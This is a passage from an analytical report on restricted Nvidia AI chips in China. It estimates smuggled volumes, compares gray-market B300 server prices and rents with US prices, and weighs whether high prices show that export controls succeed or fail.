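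A more reasonable range for the total depends on what the estimate of 204 to 12,000 chips describes. It may describe uncertainty about the average vendor, which would carry over in full to the total. Treating all three inputs as lognormal then gives a 90 percent range of about 22,000 to 930,000 chips, similar to CNAS's published range of 20,000 to 800,000.

Alternatively, the range could describe real differences between vendors, from a trader selling two servers a month to a distributor selling a hundred. Those differences largely cancel out across 75 vendors, so the range for the total shrinks to roughly 110,000 to 540,000 chips. Its center also rises to nearly 250,000, because a few large sellers raise the average to about 2,700 chips, compared with 1,565 for the median vendor.

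Epoch AI considers the first approach's range unrealistically wide and the second's unrealistically narrow. It therefore uses a compromise in which vendors differ from one another but also share good and bad years. That is sensible, since a crackdown in Malaysia or a new US rule affects many vendors at once. Its published estimate for 2024, which also uses the evidence from abroad, is 169,000 chips, with a range of 66,000 to 440,000.

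Another count of stalls or websites would therefore improve the estimate very little. Even if someone knew the exact number of vendors in 2024, the widest version of the range would still run from about 26,000 to 810,000. Sales records from a dozen typical dealers would help much more. The existing evidence on how much dealers sell is mixed. Many of the sellers the Wall Street Journal verified in 2024 got dozens of chips a month. At 50 a month, 75 vendors would sell 45,000 a year, less than half of the 118,000 in the calculation. The difference comes from a few reported deals for hundreds or thousands of chips, and journalists are more likely to hear and write about deals that large.

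Resale between dealers could also make the estimate too high, because if one vendor buys a chip from another and sells it on, both include it in their annual sales. Epoch AI acknowledges that some chips may appear in both halves of its evidence, but it describes no correction for chips that pass through several vendors within the resale half. If the average chip passed through two, the estimate of 144,000 would fall to 72,000. On the other hand, the estimate may be too low because it misses sellers who never advertise. The Wall Street Journal and the New York Times could only count dealers who wanted strangers to find them, and a distributor with a few regular customers has no need to advertise.

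The inputs for 2025 are even weaker. Fewer reports that year counted vendors, so Epoch AI widened the range to 20 to 200. It also allowed for sellers as large as Gate of the Era between April and July, while the United States restricted the H20. For those months, the model gives a vendor a 1 percent chance of selling at an annual rate above 40,000 chips.

The resale half gives a median cumulative total of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, and the half based on missing chips gives about 530,000. Epoch AI combines the two into its overall estimate of 660,000 by the end of 2025. The two halves share only five reported cases, totaling about 9,300 chips, so their rough agreement is some evidence for the estimate. But the resale half's range, 230,000 to 2.3 million, is so wide that it would have agreed with almost any serious estimate.

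## Prices and the premium over US prices

At the end of 2025, a B300 server cost about 4 million yuan in China, not much more than in the United States. By mid-November 2026, the price had risen above 22 million yuan. The premium over the US price is harder to estimate because published US prices differ by a factor of three and sellers in the two countries often aren't offering exactly the same thing.

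The premium is the Chinese price divided by the US price of the same product, minus one:

premium = P / (e × R) − 1

P is the Chinese price in yuan, e is the number of yuan to the dollar, and R is the reference price, the product's US price in dollars. At a premium of zero, the product costs the same in both countries, and at 100 percent it costs twice as much in China.

Reporters often give a multiple of the US price instead of a premium over it, and the two are easy to confuse. The "5x to 6x markup" in Ferreira's headline presumably means that a B300 server costs five to six times the US price, which is a premium of 400 to 500 percent. The Chinese portal ifeng (凤凰网) described a price of 8 million yuan, against $400,000 in the United States, as a premium of nearly two times. That is correct, but readers could easily think the server cost twice as much in China, when it cost almost three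 times as much.

### What has to match

A premium means little unless both prices are for the same model. Downing's $2.8 million "B300 rack" is almost certainly a server with eight GPUs rather than a rack with 72. Seventy-two GPUs would fill nine ordinary servers, which would cost almost $5 million at a US price of $550,000 each, and nobody in China would sell a 72-GPU rack for little more than half of that. Card names are also easy to confuse. Traders use "RTX 6000 Pro" for the card that Nvidia calls the RTX Pro 6000, but there is also an older RTX 6000 with half the memory.

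Two servers with the same GPUs can also differ in price. The GPUs and their board account for most of the cost, but the buyer also pays for processors, drives, network cards and ordinary memory. Memory was scarce in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, so it now costs more. In a server with 2,000 GB of memory, a rise from $5 to $20 per gigabyte would add $30,000.

The delivery date makes a much bigger difference. In September 2026 a server for immediate delivery cost more than 15 million yuan in Shenzhen, while one of Li Ling's contracts specified 10.3 million yuan for delivery in four to eight weeks. Against a US price of $550,000, the premium was about 307 percent for immediate delivery and 180 percent for later delivery. American buyers often have to wait for their servers too, so 180 percent may be the fairer comparison.

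Both prices also have to come from the same time. In early August, Leiphone reported that sellers who used to change their B300 prices every week were changing them every day. The exchange rate moves more slowly, but it still affects the comparison over a year or more. A dollar bought about 7.17 yuan in July 2025 and about 6.67 in November 2026, so the same yuan price equaled about 7.5 percent more in dollars by then.

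Tax alone can account for a small premium. Quoted US server prices normally exclude sales tax, but a Chinese price may include value-added tax of 13 percent. A Chinese dealer who charged the US price plus this tax would appear to charge a 13 percent premium. Few reports state whether their prices include the tax, and buyers and sellers sometimes bargain over who pays it.

Comparing Chinese and US prices directly understates the premium, because the US price normally includes the manufacturer's warranty and support, which a Chinese buyer of a restricted server doesn't get. If these are worth 5 percent of a $550,000 server, the hardware alone is worth $522,500, and a Chinese price of $1.02 million is a premium of 96 percent instead of 86.

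Prices are hardest to compare for used hardware. Many of the A100s on sale in China have run for years, so they should be compared with used servers of the same age and condition sold in the US, which have no list price.

### Reported prices, 2024 to 2026

In 2023, so few vendors could get H100s that the chip had no going price in China. The first useful prices for whole servers date from 2024, when the $103 million shipment described to the New York Times worked out to about $410,000 per eight-GPU server.

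Chinese loan records point to a similar price. China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers* (2026) describes entries that Reuters found in a credit registry run by China's central bank. Between May and December 2024, five leasing agreements covered up to 512 servers with a declared value of 1.42 billion yuan, or about 2.8 million yuan ($390,000) each. The equipment went to Century Litong, which rents out servers. One deal valued 128 eight-GPU servers at up to $450,000 each.

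The records don't name the chip in these servers, and Reuters did not establish that US rules barred it from China. One entry gives the computing power of 1,024 GPUs as "989 PFLOPs", or 989,000 trillion operations per second. That is almost exactly the output of a thousand H100s, each of which performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The H200 and the H800 are equally fast, and Nvidia could sell the H800 to China until late 2023. The H20 is far too slow to match. The declared values are therefore probably prices for H100-class servers, though not necessarily smuggled ones. They may also be somewhat high, because a company that borrows against its equipment benefits from a generous valuation.

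A comparable H100 server plausibly cost about $300,000 in the United States in 2024, in which case these values would imply a premium of 30 to 50 percent. Published prices for H200 servers in China are even rarer. H200 servers normally cost more because they have more memory.

B200 servers first reached China in large numbers in May 2025, when the Financial Times put the price at more than 4 million yuan. By July the price had fallen to between 3 and 3.5 million yuan, according to DIGITIMES. Supply seems to have been good at the time, as a distributor quoted in *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* said there was "no shortage."

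The B300 replaced the B200 as the most sought-after chip later that year. The price of a B300 server held at around 4 million yuan until after the Spring Festival in February 2026, then rose to about 7 million in April. Pan and colleagues were the first to report that a server had reached a million dollars. In June the Financial Times reported a price of more than 8 million yuan. Caijing reported that the price in Shenzhen later rose to more than 15 million yuan in September and at least 17 million on October 10.

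Most of these figures are quotes, which may differ from what buyers pay. Leiphone's *黄仁勋归期悬而未决，买GPU的人已经不敢下单* ("With Jensen Huang's return unresolved, GPU buyers no longer dare to order") instead reports that sellers closed deals for immediate delivery at more than 22 million yuan on November 18. A week later, the Washington Post heard quotes of $3 million to $3.4 million (20 to 22.7 million yuan) in Huaqiangbei. The two reports support each other, although neither gives the number of servers sold.

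The December figures are less certain. *华强北B300整机喊到2400万元前夜，DeepSeek摊开了国产推理算力的经济账*, an article on the Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体), puts asking prices for B300 servers in Huaqiangbei at nearly 24 million yuan. The South China Morning Post reported $3 million, or about 20 million yuan. Citing the same newspaper report, 方 (2026) adds in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* that resellers in Shenzhen had long since run out of B300 servers, and that buyers who needed a machine at once had to take an H200, H100 or A100. An asking price for a server that nobody can deliver reflects what the seller hopes to get, and it could change by millions without a sale.

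The table gives prices in yuan. Where a source reported only dollars, the yuan figure uses a rate of 6.67.

| Date of price | Hardware | Price (yuan) | Source | Informants or evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May to December 2024 | Eight-GPU server, probably H100 class | About 2.8 million | China Money Network | Loan records for up to 512 servers |
| May 2025 | B200 server | Over 4 million | Financial Times | Documents and interviews |
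| July 2025 | B200 server | 3 to 3.5 million | DIGITIMES | Number not given |
| July 2025 | B200 server | Over 3 million | BNN Bloomberg | Traders, number not given |
| July 2025 | H20 server | Over 1 million | BNN Bloomberg | Industry sources, number not given |
| Late 2025 | B300 server | About 4 million | Pan and colleagues | Four industry sources |
| Late 2025 | A100 server | About 200,000 | Financial Times, in Tom's Hardware | Several traders |
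| Early 2026 | RTX Pro 6000 card | About 50,000 | Financial Times, in Tom's Hardware | Several traders |
| After February 2026 holiday | B300 server | Just over 4 million | Leiphone | Several insiders |
| April 2026 | B300 server | About 7 million | Pan and colleagues | Four industry sources |
| April 2026 | B300 server | 5.5 to 7 million | Caijing | Several people in the trade |
| June 2026 | B300 server | Over 8 million | Financial Times, in Tom's Hardware | Several traders |
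| June 2026 | A100 server | Up to 600,000 | Financial Times, in Tom's Hardware | Several traders |
| June 2026 | RTX Pro 6000 card | Up to 130,000 | Financial Times, in Tom's Hardware | Several traders |
| Early August 2026 | B300 server | Over 12 million | Leiphone | Several insiders |
| September 2026 | B300 server | Over 15 million | Caijing | Several people in the trade |
| October 10, 2026 | B300 server | At least 17 million | Caijing | Number not given |
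| Early November 2026 | B300 server | About 18.7 million ($2.8 million) | Downing | Number not given |
| November 18, 2026 | B300 server | Over 22 million | Leiphone | Sale price; number not given |
| Late November 2026 | B300 server | 20 to 22.7 million ($3 million to $3.4 million) | Washington Post | Sellers in Huaqiangbei |
| December 2, 2026 | B300 server | Nearly 24 million | TMTPost | Asking price; number not given |
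| Early December 2026 | B300 server | About 20 million ($3 million) | South China Morning Post, in 方 | Number not given |

The price of a B300 server rose about 5.5-fold between the end of February and mid-November, doubling roughly every three and a half months. No single source covers the whole period, but the reports overlap enough to make the overall trend fairly clear. In April, for example, Reuters and Caijing both reported 7 million yuan from different informants, though for Caijing this was the top of a range.

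### Why the dollar figures contradict each other

Many readers saw the Financial Times prices from June 2026 on technology websites, which converted them into dollars in different ways. Tom's Hardware gives the top price of an A100 server, 600,000 yuan, as $82,000 in its headline and as both $82,000 and $67,000 in the article. At the exchange rate of the time, about 6.79 yuan to the dollar, 600,000 yuan was about $88,000.

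The lower figure implies 8.96 yuan to the dollar, a rate that has not applied for decades. The article's conversions for the RTX Pro 6000 use the same rate, giving $5,580 for 50,000 yuan and $14,500 for 130,000 yuan. A British pound has cost around 9 yuan in recent years, so the writer may have converted the prices into pounds and labeled them as dollars.

Thubron, in *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, correctly converts the same 50,000 yuan to $7,363, but the article's server prices have a smaller inconsistency. At the rate that turns 4 million yuan into $589,000, 8 million yuan should be about $1.18 million, but the article gives $1.1 million. Part of the difference may be rounding. Over a US price of $400,000, the premium is 175 percent at $1.1 million and 195 percent at $1.18 million.

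These errors are too small to hide the rise in B300 prices, but they can distort comparisons between products. For example, the RTX Pro 6000 price in Tom's Hardware was about a quarter below the actual price.

### The premium from late 2025 to April 2026

The best figures for a calculation come from Pan and colleagues, because they give Chinese and US prices for the same two dates along with an exchange rate. In April 2026 a B300 server cost about 7 million yuan, and a dollar bought 6.8302 yuan:

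7,000,000 / 6.8302 ≈ $1,025,000

Two of the four sources put the US price at about $550,000, which makes the Chinese price 86 percent higher.

In late 2025, Nvidia's best server sold for about 4 million yuan on China's gray market, or $571,000 at 7 yuan to the dollar, compared with about $500,000 in the US. The premium was roughly 15 percent (14 percent at that exchange rate and 17 percent at the April rate). If the 4 million yuan included value-added tax, the price before tax was about $506,000, so there was almost no premium even though someone had to get the server past US export controls.

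Tax accounts for much less of the April premium. Without value-added tax, the 7 million yuan price falls to about 6.2 million yuan ($907,000), still 65 percent above the US price.

The Chinese price rose by 75 percent in yuan, and the yuan gained about 2.5 percent against the dollar. Because the US price also rose, by 10 percent, the ratio of the Chinese price to the US price increased by only 63 percent, from 1.14 to 1.86.

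The 86 percent premium for April may be a little high for a typical deal. Caijing later reported April prices in Shenzhen of 5.5 to 7 million yuan, and the low end of that range is a premium of 46 percent. Prices were moving quickly that month, and Reuters' sources may have seen prices from later in the month.

According to DIGITIMES, the B200's premium in July 2025 was 50 percent over standard prices. Later figures suggest that the premium fell to about 15 percent in the second half of 2025 and then rose to 86 percent, though the fall may not be real. A Chinese price of 3 to 3.5 million yuan with a 50 percent premium implies a US price of only $280,000 to $325,000, whereas Reuters' sources put the B300 server at $500,000 a few months later.

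The B300 has more memory than the B200 but does 8-bit arithmetic at about the same speed. A US price gap of more than 50 percent seems large for that difference, so the two reference prices may include different equipment. If a B200 server cost $400,000 in the United States in July 2025, the premium was between 5 and 22 percent then and hardly fell afterward.

### How the US price decides the answer

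Published US prices for a B300 server vary widely. The Financial Times gave nearly $400,000 in June 2026, two months after Reuters' sources gave $550,000. Caijing also used $550,000 in October, calling it the factory price, and may have taken the figure from Reuters or from a separate source. Ferreira's multiple of five to six fits a US price of $500,000 to $600,000. Some estimates range from $770,000 to $1.2 million.

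These prices may not be for identical products. The Financial Times gave a price for the DGX B300, Nvidia's own-brand server, but Supermicro and others build servers around the same GPU board, and reporters also use "DGX" loosely for any eight-GPU server. A basic machine can cost much less than one with fast network cards, several thousand gigabytes of memory and a support contract. The highest estimates might also reflect the memory shortage or quick delivery, but the sources don't break them down.

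The premium on a server that sells for $3 million in China can be anywhere from 150 percent to 500 percent, depending on which plausible US price a reporter uses. The Chinese price is 6 times a US price of $500,000, 5 times one of $600,000, 3.9 times one of $770,000, and 2.5 times one of $1.2 million. It is 7.5 times the Financial Times reference price, but that price was six months old by December, and US prices had probably risen in the meantime.

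The next table shows the premium over two sets of reference prices. One column uses the Reuters prices of $500,000 for late 2025 and $550,000 from April 2026 on. The other uses the Financial Times price of $400,000 throughout. The exchange rate falls from 7.0 yuan per dollar in late 2025 to 6.67 in November 2026.

| Date | Chinese price (yuan) | In dollars | Premium with Reuters' US price | Premium with the Financial Times' US price |
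|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million | $571,000 | 14% | 43% |
| April 2026 | 7 million | $1.02 million | 86% | 156% |
| June 2026 | 8 million | $1.18 million | 114% | 195% |
| Early August 2026 | 12 million | $1.78 million | 223% | 344% |
| September 2026 | 15 million | $2.24 million | 307% | 460% |
| October 10, 2026 | 17 million | $2.54 million | 361% | 534% |
| November 18, 2026 | 22 million | $3.30 million | 500% | 725% |

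The later rows are less reliable because they compare new Chinese prices with US prices from the spring. If US server prices have risen since then, the true premiums are lower. With a US price of $1.2 million, for example, the November premium would be 175 percent.

The size of the premium is uncertain, but it rose under every estimate of the US price. It would have stayed at 14 percent only if the US price of a B300 server had reached about $2.9 million by November, and even the highest estimate is less than half of that. Most of the available sources put the US price at $500,000 to $600,000, so the best guess is probably a premium of around 400 to 500 percent for immediate delivery in late 2026.

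### Older servers and workstation cards

Cheaper hardware rose in price faster than the B300 between late 2025 and June 2026. The B300 server doubled in price, while the A100 server tripled from about 200,000 yuan to as much as 600,000. The RTX Pro 6000 card rose 160 percent, from 50,000 yuan to as much as 130,000. The June figures for the A100 server and the RTX Pro 6000 are the highest that traders mentioned, so typical prices may have risen less.

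American retailers sold the RTX Pro 6000 for around $8,500 when it came out in 2025. At the start of 2026, it sold in China for 50,000 yuan, or about $7,100, so it may have been about a sixth cheaper there than in the United States. By June, the Chinese price had risen to 130,000 yuan, or about $19,100, a premium of 125 percent over the 2025 US price. These comparisons are rough, because memory costs have probably raised the US price too. But the lower Chinese price at the start of 2026 suggests that US restrictions don't always make a product more expensive in China.

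The A100 has no such reference price, but its Chinese price per unit of computing power can be compared with that of other hardware in the same market. An A100 server has a total processing performance (TPP, the measure US rules use) of about 40,000, an RTX Pro 6000 has about 8,000, and a B300 server has at least 288,000. In late 2025 or early 2026, one unit of TPP cost about 5 yuan in an A100 server, 6 in an RTX Pro 6000 and 14 in a B300 server. In June 2026, it cost 15, 16 and 28 yuan respectively.

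The two cheaper products cost nearly the same per unit of computing power at both dates, although the A100 is an old datacenter GPU and the other is a new workstation card. The B300 cost more per unit, presumably because it has much more memory and its GPUs exchange data faster. As prices rose, the B300's price per unit went from almost three times the A100's to less than twice.

TPP also understates what the B300 can do for companies that run finished models. The chip performs 14,000 trillion operations per second with 4-bit numbers, according to Pan and colleagues. The A100 performs 624 trillion with 8-bit integers, its fastest common format for AI work. For a model that works well with 4-bit numbers, a B300 server performs about 22 times as many operations per second as an A100 server, but in June it cost only about 13 times as much. The A100 server was therefore more expensive for the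 amount of work it could do, even before electricity.

Universities appear to have paid far more than traders charged. The 56 chips in the C4ADS procurement records cost about $30,000 each on average, while A100 servers cost about $3,600 per GPU in late 2025. The comparison is imperfect because the universities bought several models and C4ADS may not have been able to separate the price of every chip from that of other equipment in the contract. Suppliers that issue proper invoices and take part in public tenders can also charge for the paperwork. For these reasons, tender prices are a poor guide to what private buyers pay.

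### A B300 deal at $2 million a server

*Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes financing documents, obtained by Bloomberg, showing that Moonshot agreed in August 2026 to rent 32 Supermicro servers with B300s in Qingyang, a city in western China. The documents give a value of 432 million yuan ($64.8 million), or 13.5 million yuan (about $2 million) per server, but it is unclear what that price covers. Moonshot disputes the documents and denies any business relationship with the owner of the servers.

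The servers belong to Lingmeixin, a Beijing-based company that presents itself online as a DJI drone distributor. Its supplier was mainly a liquor business that had only recently moved into AI. Lingmeixin borrowed 200 million yuan from a Beijing bank to pay for the servers, using them and the Moonshot contract as collateral.

Bloomberg estimated that the price was roughly 350 percent above the going US rate. Stan treats the 432 million yuan as the value of the rental, but the Taiwanese financial site Anue (鉅亨網) calls it a valuation of the servers. If it is a valuation, Bloomberg's estimate implies a US price of about $450,000 per server, which is between the figures from the Financial Times and Reuters. The Chinese price also fits the market at the time, when sellers were asking more than 12 million yuan per server in early August and more than 15 million in September.

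A price of 13.5 million yuan per server would be odd for a short rental, because it would cover almost six years at 190,000 yuan a month, the highest rate that Pan and colleagues found in April. Rents may have risen by August, but a customer would be unlikely to pay the full price of a server to use it for only a year or two. The 432 million yuan is therefore more likely to be the value of the machines, unless the contract runs for several years.

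## What it costs to rent the same hardware

Rental rates reflect the current value of computing in China more directly than sale prices do. Someone who buys a B300 server for 22 million yuan gets several years of computing and a machine to resell, but also takes on the risk that it breaks without a warranty or attracts US sanctions. A renter pays only for the computing, by the hour or month.

Dealers who expect B300 servers to cost more next spring will pay more for one today, but that expectation gives a company that needs computing for this month's users no reason to pay a higher rent. Owners who worry about their own risks will ask for more, which raises rents somewhat. But a server already installed in a data center costs little to keep running, so an owner without a better offer will probably accept what tenants are willing to pay.

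An average month has 730 hours, so an eight-GPU server provides 5,840 GPU-hours a month. Rents in China are usually monthly, and dividing a server's rent by 5,840 gives the price per GPU-hour, the unit usually used elsewhere.

### The end of the Chinese discount

In September 2024, the Financial Times found that restricted chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. According to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*, Chinese data centers charged $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, compared with about $10 in the US. This works out to 75 cents per GPU instead of $1.25, a 40 percent discount. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s AI Chip Renting Services In China Are Much Cheaper* adds that small cloud providers charged the lower rate. If they offered less support than their American competitors, the discount for equivalent service was smaller.

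The newspaper surveyed rents again in June 2026 and found that Chinese rates matched or exceeded US rates. Tom's Hardware attributes the earlier discount to plentiful smuggled supply, which the crackdown of early 2026 cut off. That probably explains most of the discount, although some of the A100s for rent in 2024 must have entered China legally before the ban.

Rents were also rising outside China, so Chinese rents had to rise faster to catch up. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) cites an index from Liquid Compute, a New York start-up that tracks more than 200 data center companies. On that index, the rent of a B300 rose from $4.55 an hour in November 2025 to $7.72 at the end of October 2026.

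Other published rents give less support to the idea that renting is now more expensive in China. Many of them come from Shanghai Metals Market (SMM), a metals price-reporting company that now also covers computing power. SMM's *H200 price rises to 140,000 yuan/month* (2026) reports data centers' asking rents in early August. The table also includes the highest B300 rent that Reuters' sources mentioned in April, with each price converted at the exchange rate of the time.

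| Date | Server | Monthly rent (yuan) | Per GPU-hour | Terms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | B300 | Up to 190,000 | $4.76 | One year | Pan and colleagues |
| August 2026 | H200 | 140,000 | $3.56 | Not given | SMM |
| August 2026 | B200 | 100,000 | $2.54 | For sale with a tenant | SMM |
| August 2026 | H100 | 76,000 | $1.93 | At least one year | SMM |

Renting an H100 was slightly cheaper in China than in the United States, where SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, put the on-demand rate at $2.00 to $2.70 in March. Renting a B300 was probably cheaper in China too. Liquid Compute's chief executive, Ronit Jain, said the company's B300 rate rose steadily until October, which would put it at roughly $5.90 in April, about a quarter more than the highest Chinese rent. Yet buying a B300 server in April cost 86 percent more in China than in the US.

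SMM's composite index shows a similar pattern. It stood at 16.535 yuan, or about $2.48, per H100-equivalent hour on November 20, according to Yicai Global's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the rent of an actual H100 at $2.95 an hour. But the Chinese index also includes H20s, Huawei chips and RTX 4090 gaming cards, so it is a poor measure of what an H100 costs to rent.

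These figures come from different dates and kinds of contract, while the Financial Times set out to compare the two countries directly. It is fairly clear that the large discount of 2024 has gone, but less clear whether Chinese renters now pay more than American ones, and this may vary by chip.

### What a quoted rent includes

Rents are harder to compare than sale prices because rental contracts have more terms, the most important of which is length. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes separate price indices for each common contract length, from on-demand to five years. A customer who commits to a year usually pays less per hour than one who can leave at any time, so Liquid Compute's rate may have been higher than the April rent in China partly because it covered shorter contracts.

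Old contracts also keep some rents below the market. The B200 server in the table rented for less than an H200 server, although its chips are more than twice as fast. Its owner was selling it with the lease attached, and the tenant had most likely agreed on the rent before prices rose. SMM reported in July that one platform had signed a long-term contract for servers with RTX 4090 gaming cards at 5,800 yuan a month the previous October and was now renting them out at 6,800.

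Many of the biggest Chinese deals run for years. Yicai's *China's Hec Tech Jumps After Landing Another Computing Services Deal* (2026) describes a five-year contract worth 13 to 15 billion yuan, under which the customer pays a monthly fee for each server that passes an acceptance test. The customer keeps paying the agreed fee even if market rents change, so the average rent Chinese companies pay changes much more slowly than the rent on new contracts.

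Differences in service and tax also complicate the comparison. SMM's standard monthly rent for an H100 server includes the GPUs' electricity, an internet connection of up to 1 gigabit per second and 13 percent value-added tax. Hosting and day-to-day operation cost extra. American cloud companies often include support and software in their hourly prices but leave out sales tax. Without the value-added tax, the August rent for an H100 falls from $1.93 to $1.71 an hour.

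Government subsidies can make the real cost lower than the stated rent. Xingyun Technology's *Announcement on Signing Major Contract and Framework Agreement* covers 32 GPU servers rented from a state-owned supplier for an initial five years. The total is 299.57 million yuan, or about 156,000 yuan per server per month if it all applies to those five years. During a three-year extension that follows, the supplier receives 30 percent of Xingyun's net profit from the servers. Any subsidy the supplier obtains for the project belongs to Xingyun, which can deduct it from the rent. If subsidies covered a fifth of the cost, Xingyun would pay about 125,000 yuan per server per month. The announcement doesn't name the chips, so the deal doesn't establish the rent for a B300 server.

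Occupancy mainly affects owners. A data center that charges $7.19 an hour but rents out a GPU only two-thirds of the time earns about as much as one that rents out the same GPU full-time for $4.76. Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026) quotes Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, as saying that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time". Capacity is short at busy hours and idle at others, and places with cheap electricity often lack customers. Zheng also pointed out that a rented GPU may not be doing useful work. A large company that leases servers to secure them for later pays full rent while they sit idle, so a high rent can partly reflect fear of a shortage.

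These objections apply mostly to comparisons between countries, and less to a series that one company collects on constant terms. For example, SMM reported that the rent for an H200 server rose from a range of 120,000 to 135,000 yuan to 140,000 yuan, and differences in tax or service are unlikely to explain that rise.

### Rents after the remote access rule

Rents rose in China and fell elsewhere after the US restricted remote access in November 2026. By early December, one reseller said B300 rents in China had risen nearly 10 percent since mid-November. Liquid Compute's rate outside China fell 7 percent between the end of October and November 24, from $7.72 to $7.19, and Jain expected it to keep falling. 金融界's *SemiAnalysis称英伟达B300、GB300租赁合同价11月环比降10%，马斯克称算力市场已分为两个定价体系* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis found contract rents for the B300 and GB300, a related chip, fell 10 percent in November.

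The new rule plausibly caused both movements. It pushed some Chinese companies to look for computing at home, while Asian data centers that had lost Chinese customers offered their capacity to Americans. In one such case, reported in *The Information*'s *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*, Moonshot dropped a plan to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia the week Washington announced the rule. However, the evidence that rents rose in China comes from a single reseller, who benefits if customers think rents are going up.

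The decline outside China was also uneven. In response to the SemiAnalysis figures, Elon Musk said that rents were still rising sharply for large clusters with fast connections, and falling only for those with fewer than about 5,000 GPUs and slower networks. His company SpaceX was trying to rent GB300s at the time. If he is right, the falling rents are the better comparison for much of China's gray market, where a deal may involve only a few dozen servers. The disputed Moonshot contract in Qingyang, for example, covers 32 machines with a total of 256 GPUs.

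Rent levels outside China are also uncertain. EconoTimes put the B300 at $10.85 an hour on November 28, about 50 percent above Liquid Compute's figure from four days earlier, though both indices showed rents falling.

### How long a server takes to earn back its price

Dividing a server's price by its monthly rent gives the payback period, the number of months it takes to earn back what the owner paid. Pan and colleagues' April figures allow this calculation for the B300. A rent of 190,000 yuan was worth about $27,800, or $4.76 for each of 5,840 GPU-hours, and the server cost 7 million yuan:

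7,000,000 / 190,000 ≈ 37 months

This leaves out the owner's expenses. A server that draws 14 kilowatts uses about 10,000 kilowatt-hours a month, which costs about 5,000 yuan at half a yuan per kilowatt-hour. The owner also pays for cooling, space and staff. If these expenses totaled 20,000 yuan a month, the payback period would be 41 months. If the server also went unrented one month in five, the payback period would be over four years.

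A three-year payback, before expenses, seems to be a normal expectation in the Chinese trade. In July, SMM used that period and a monthly rent of 11,500 to 12,000 yuan to estimate the purchase cost of RTX 5090 hardware at about 400,000 yuan. SMM gives this as the cost of a card, but the figure only makes sense for a whole server. By the three-year standard, the B300's April price in China was in line with its rent, even though it was far above the US price.

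By mid-November the server cost more than 22 million yuan. To earn that back in 37 months, an owner would need to charge about 600,000 yuan a month, or roughly $15 per GPU-hour.

Few Chinese rents for the B300 in late 2026 have been published, but three estimates all come to well under 600,000 yuan a month. Liquid Compute's rate of $7.19 an hour works out to about 280,000 yuan a month, and EconoTimes' $10.85 to about 420,000. EconoTimes also reports that a B300 rents for 1.6 times as much as an H200. Applying that ratio to the H200 rent that SMM reported in August gives only 220,000 yuan.

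A server bought for 22 million yuan and rented out at 280,000 yuan a month takes six and a half years to pay for itself. To do so in the usual three years, it would have to cost about 10 million yuan. Outside China, a server bought for $550,000 and rented out at $7.19 per GPU per hour pays for itself in 13 months, although that price dates from the spring and may now be too low.

### Why buyers might pay more than the rent justifies

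A buyer might accept such a low rent because he expects it to rise. Starting from 280,000 yuan a month, the rent would have to grow by about 56 percent a year for him to recover 22 million yuan in 37 months. Liquid Compute's B300 rate rose 58 percent in the year to November 2026, so the buyer would be betting on three more years of similar growth, during which Nvidia will presumably release faster chips.

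Contracts outside China suggest that tenants expect something much milder. 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* cites B200 rents from the price tracker Silicon Data. Between May and November 2026, rents for immediate use rose 28 percent, those on 12-month contracts 22 percent, and those on 24-month contracts 14 percent. A two-year rent is roughly the average of the rents for its first and second years, so if the one-year and two-year rates were equal in May, the second year's rent rose by only about 6 percent (2 × 14 − 22). Tenants may therefore see much of the recent increase as temporary, though Chinese tenants could reasonably be more pessimistic about future supply.

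Resale value is a more convincing explanation. A buyer who pays 22 million yuan for a server and rents it out for 280,000 a month collects about 3.4 million in a year. Before expenses, he breaks even if he can then sell the server for 18.6 million, 15 percent less than he paid. After a year in which the price rose more than fivefold, expecting it to fall by no more than 15 percent could seem cautious. For an owner who bought earlier, renting the server out for another year is better than selling it now only if its price won't fall much more than that.

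Lenders may be less confident. The Beijing bank's loan for the Qingyang servers was only 46 percent of the 432 million yuan in the documents, a figure that the Thai business site bangkokbiznews (2026) also treats as the value of the machines. The bank would get its money back even if the servers sold for half that amount, although the borrower may not have asked for more.

Very few people may also be buying at 22 million yuan. Leiphone reported completed sales at that price but not how many. A company that needs a few servers immediately and can't find any to rent might pay almost any price, and a handful of such purchases could set the price that every dealer in Shenzhen quotes. Most of the B300s available for rent probably cost their owners much less. An owner who paid 4 million yuan in late 2025 would earn it back in 21 months at the April rent, and can make a good profit at rents that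 would mean large losses for someone who bought in November.

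## What high prices say about supply, demand and export controls

In late November 2026, a B300 server cost five or six times as much in Shenzhen as in the United States, assuming the US price was still about $550,000. Some people take this as proof that US export controls work, because the chip has become so scarce in China. Others conclude that the controls have failed, because dealers there are still offering it.

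### Two arguments about the same market

The scarcity argument, which holds that the controls work, has four steps:

1. A B300 server costs far more in China than in the United States.
2. If traders could bring in as many servers as Chinese companies wanted, competition would shrink the difference to roughly the cost of shipping and tax.
3. So traders can't bring in enough.
4. US export controls are what stops them, so the controls work.

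In April 2026, Semafor treated the rush for B300s as a sign that US restrictions had hurt China's technology industry. A reader commenting on the June article in Tom's Hardware wrote, "Probably the best indicator of anti-smuggling effectiveness is black-market pricing."

The availability argument is shorter:

1. The controls exist to keep chips like the B300 out of China.
2. A buyer with enough money can get one there.
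3. So the controls have failed.

Ferreira wrote that finding restricted chips in Shenzhen is "simply a matter of asking the right person". An early 2025 Calcalist article argued that the gray market was overshadowing the controls. Its main example was James Luo, a Shenzhen trader whose customer in Shanghai had put about $3 million into escrow for a dozen Blackwell servers.

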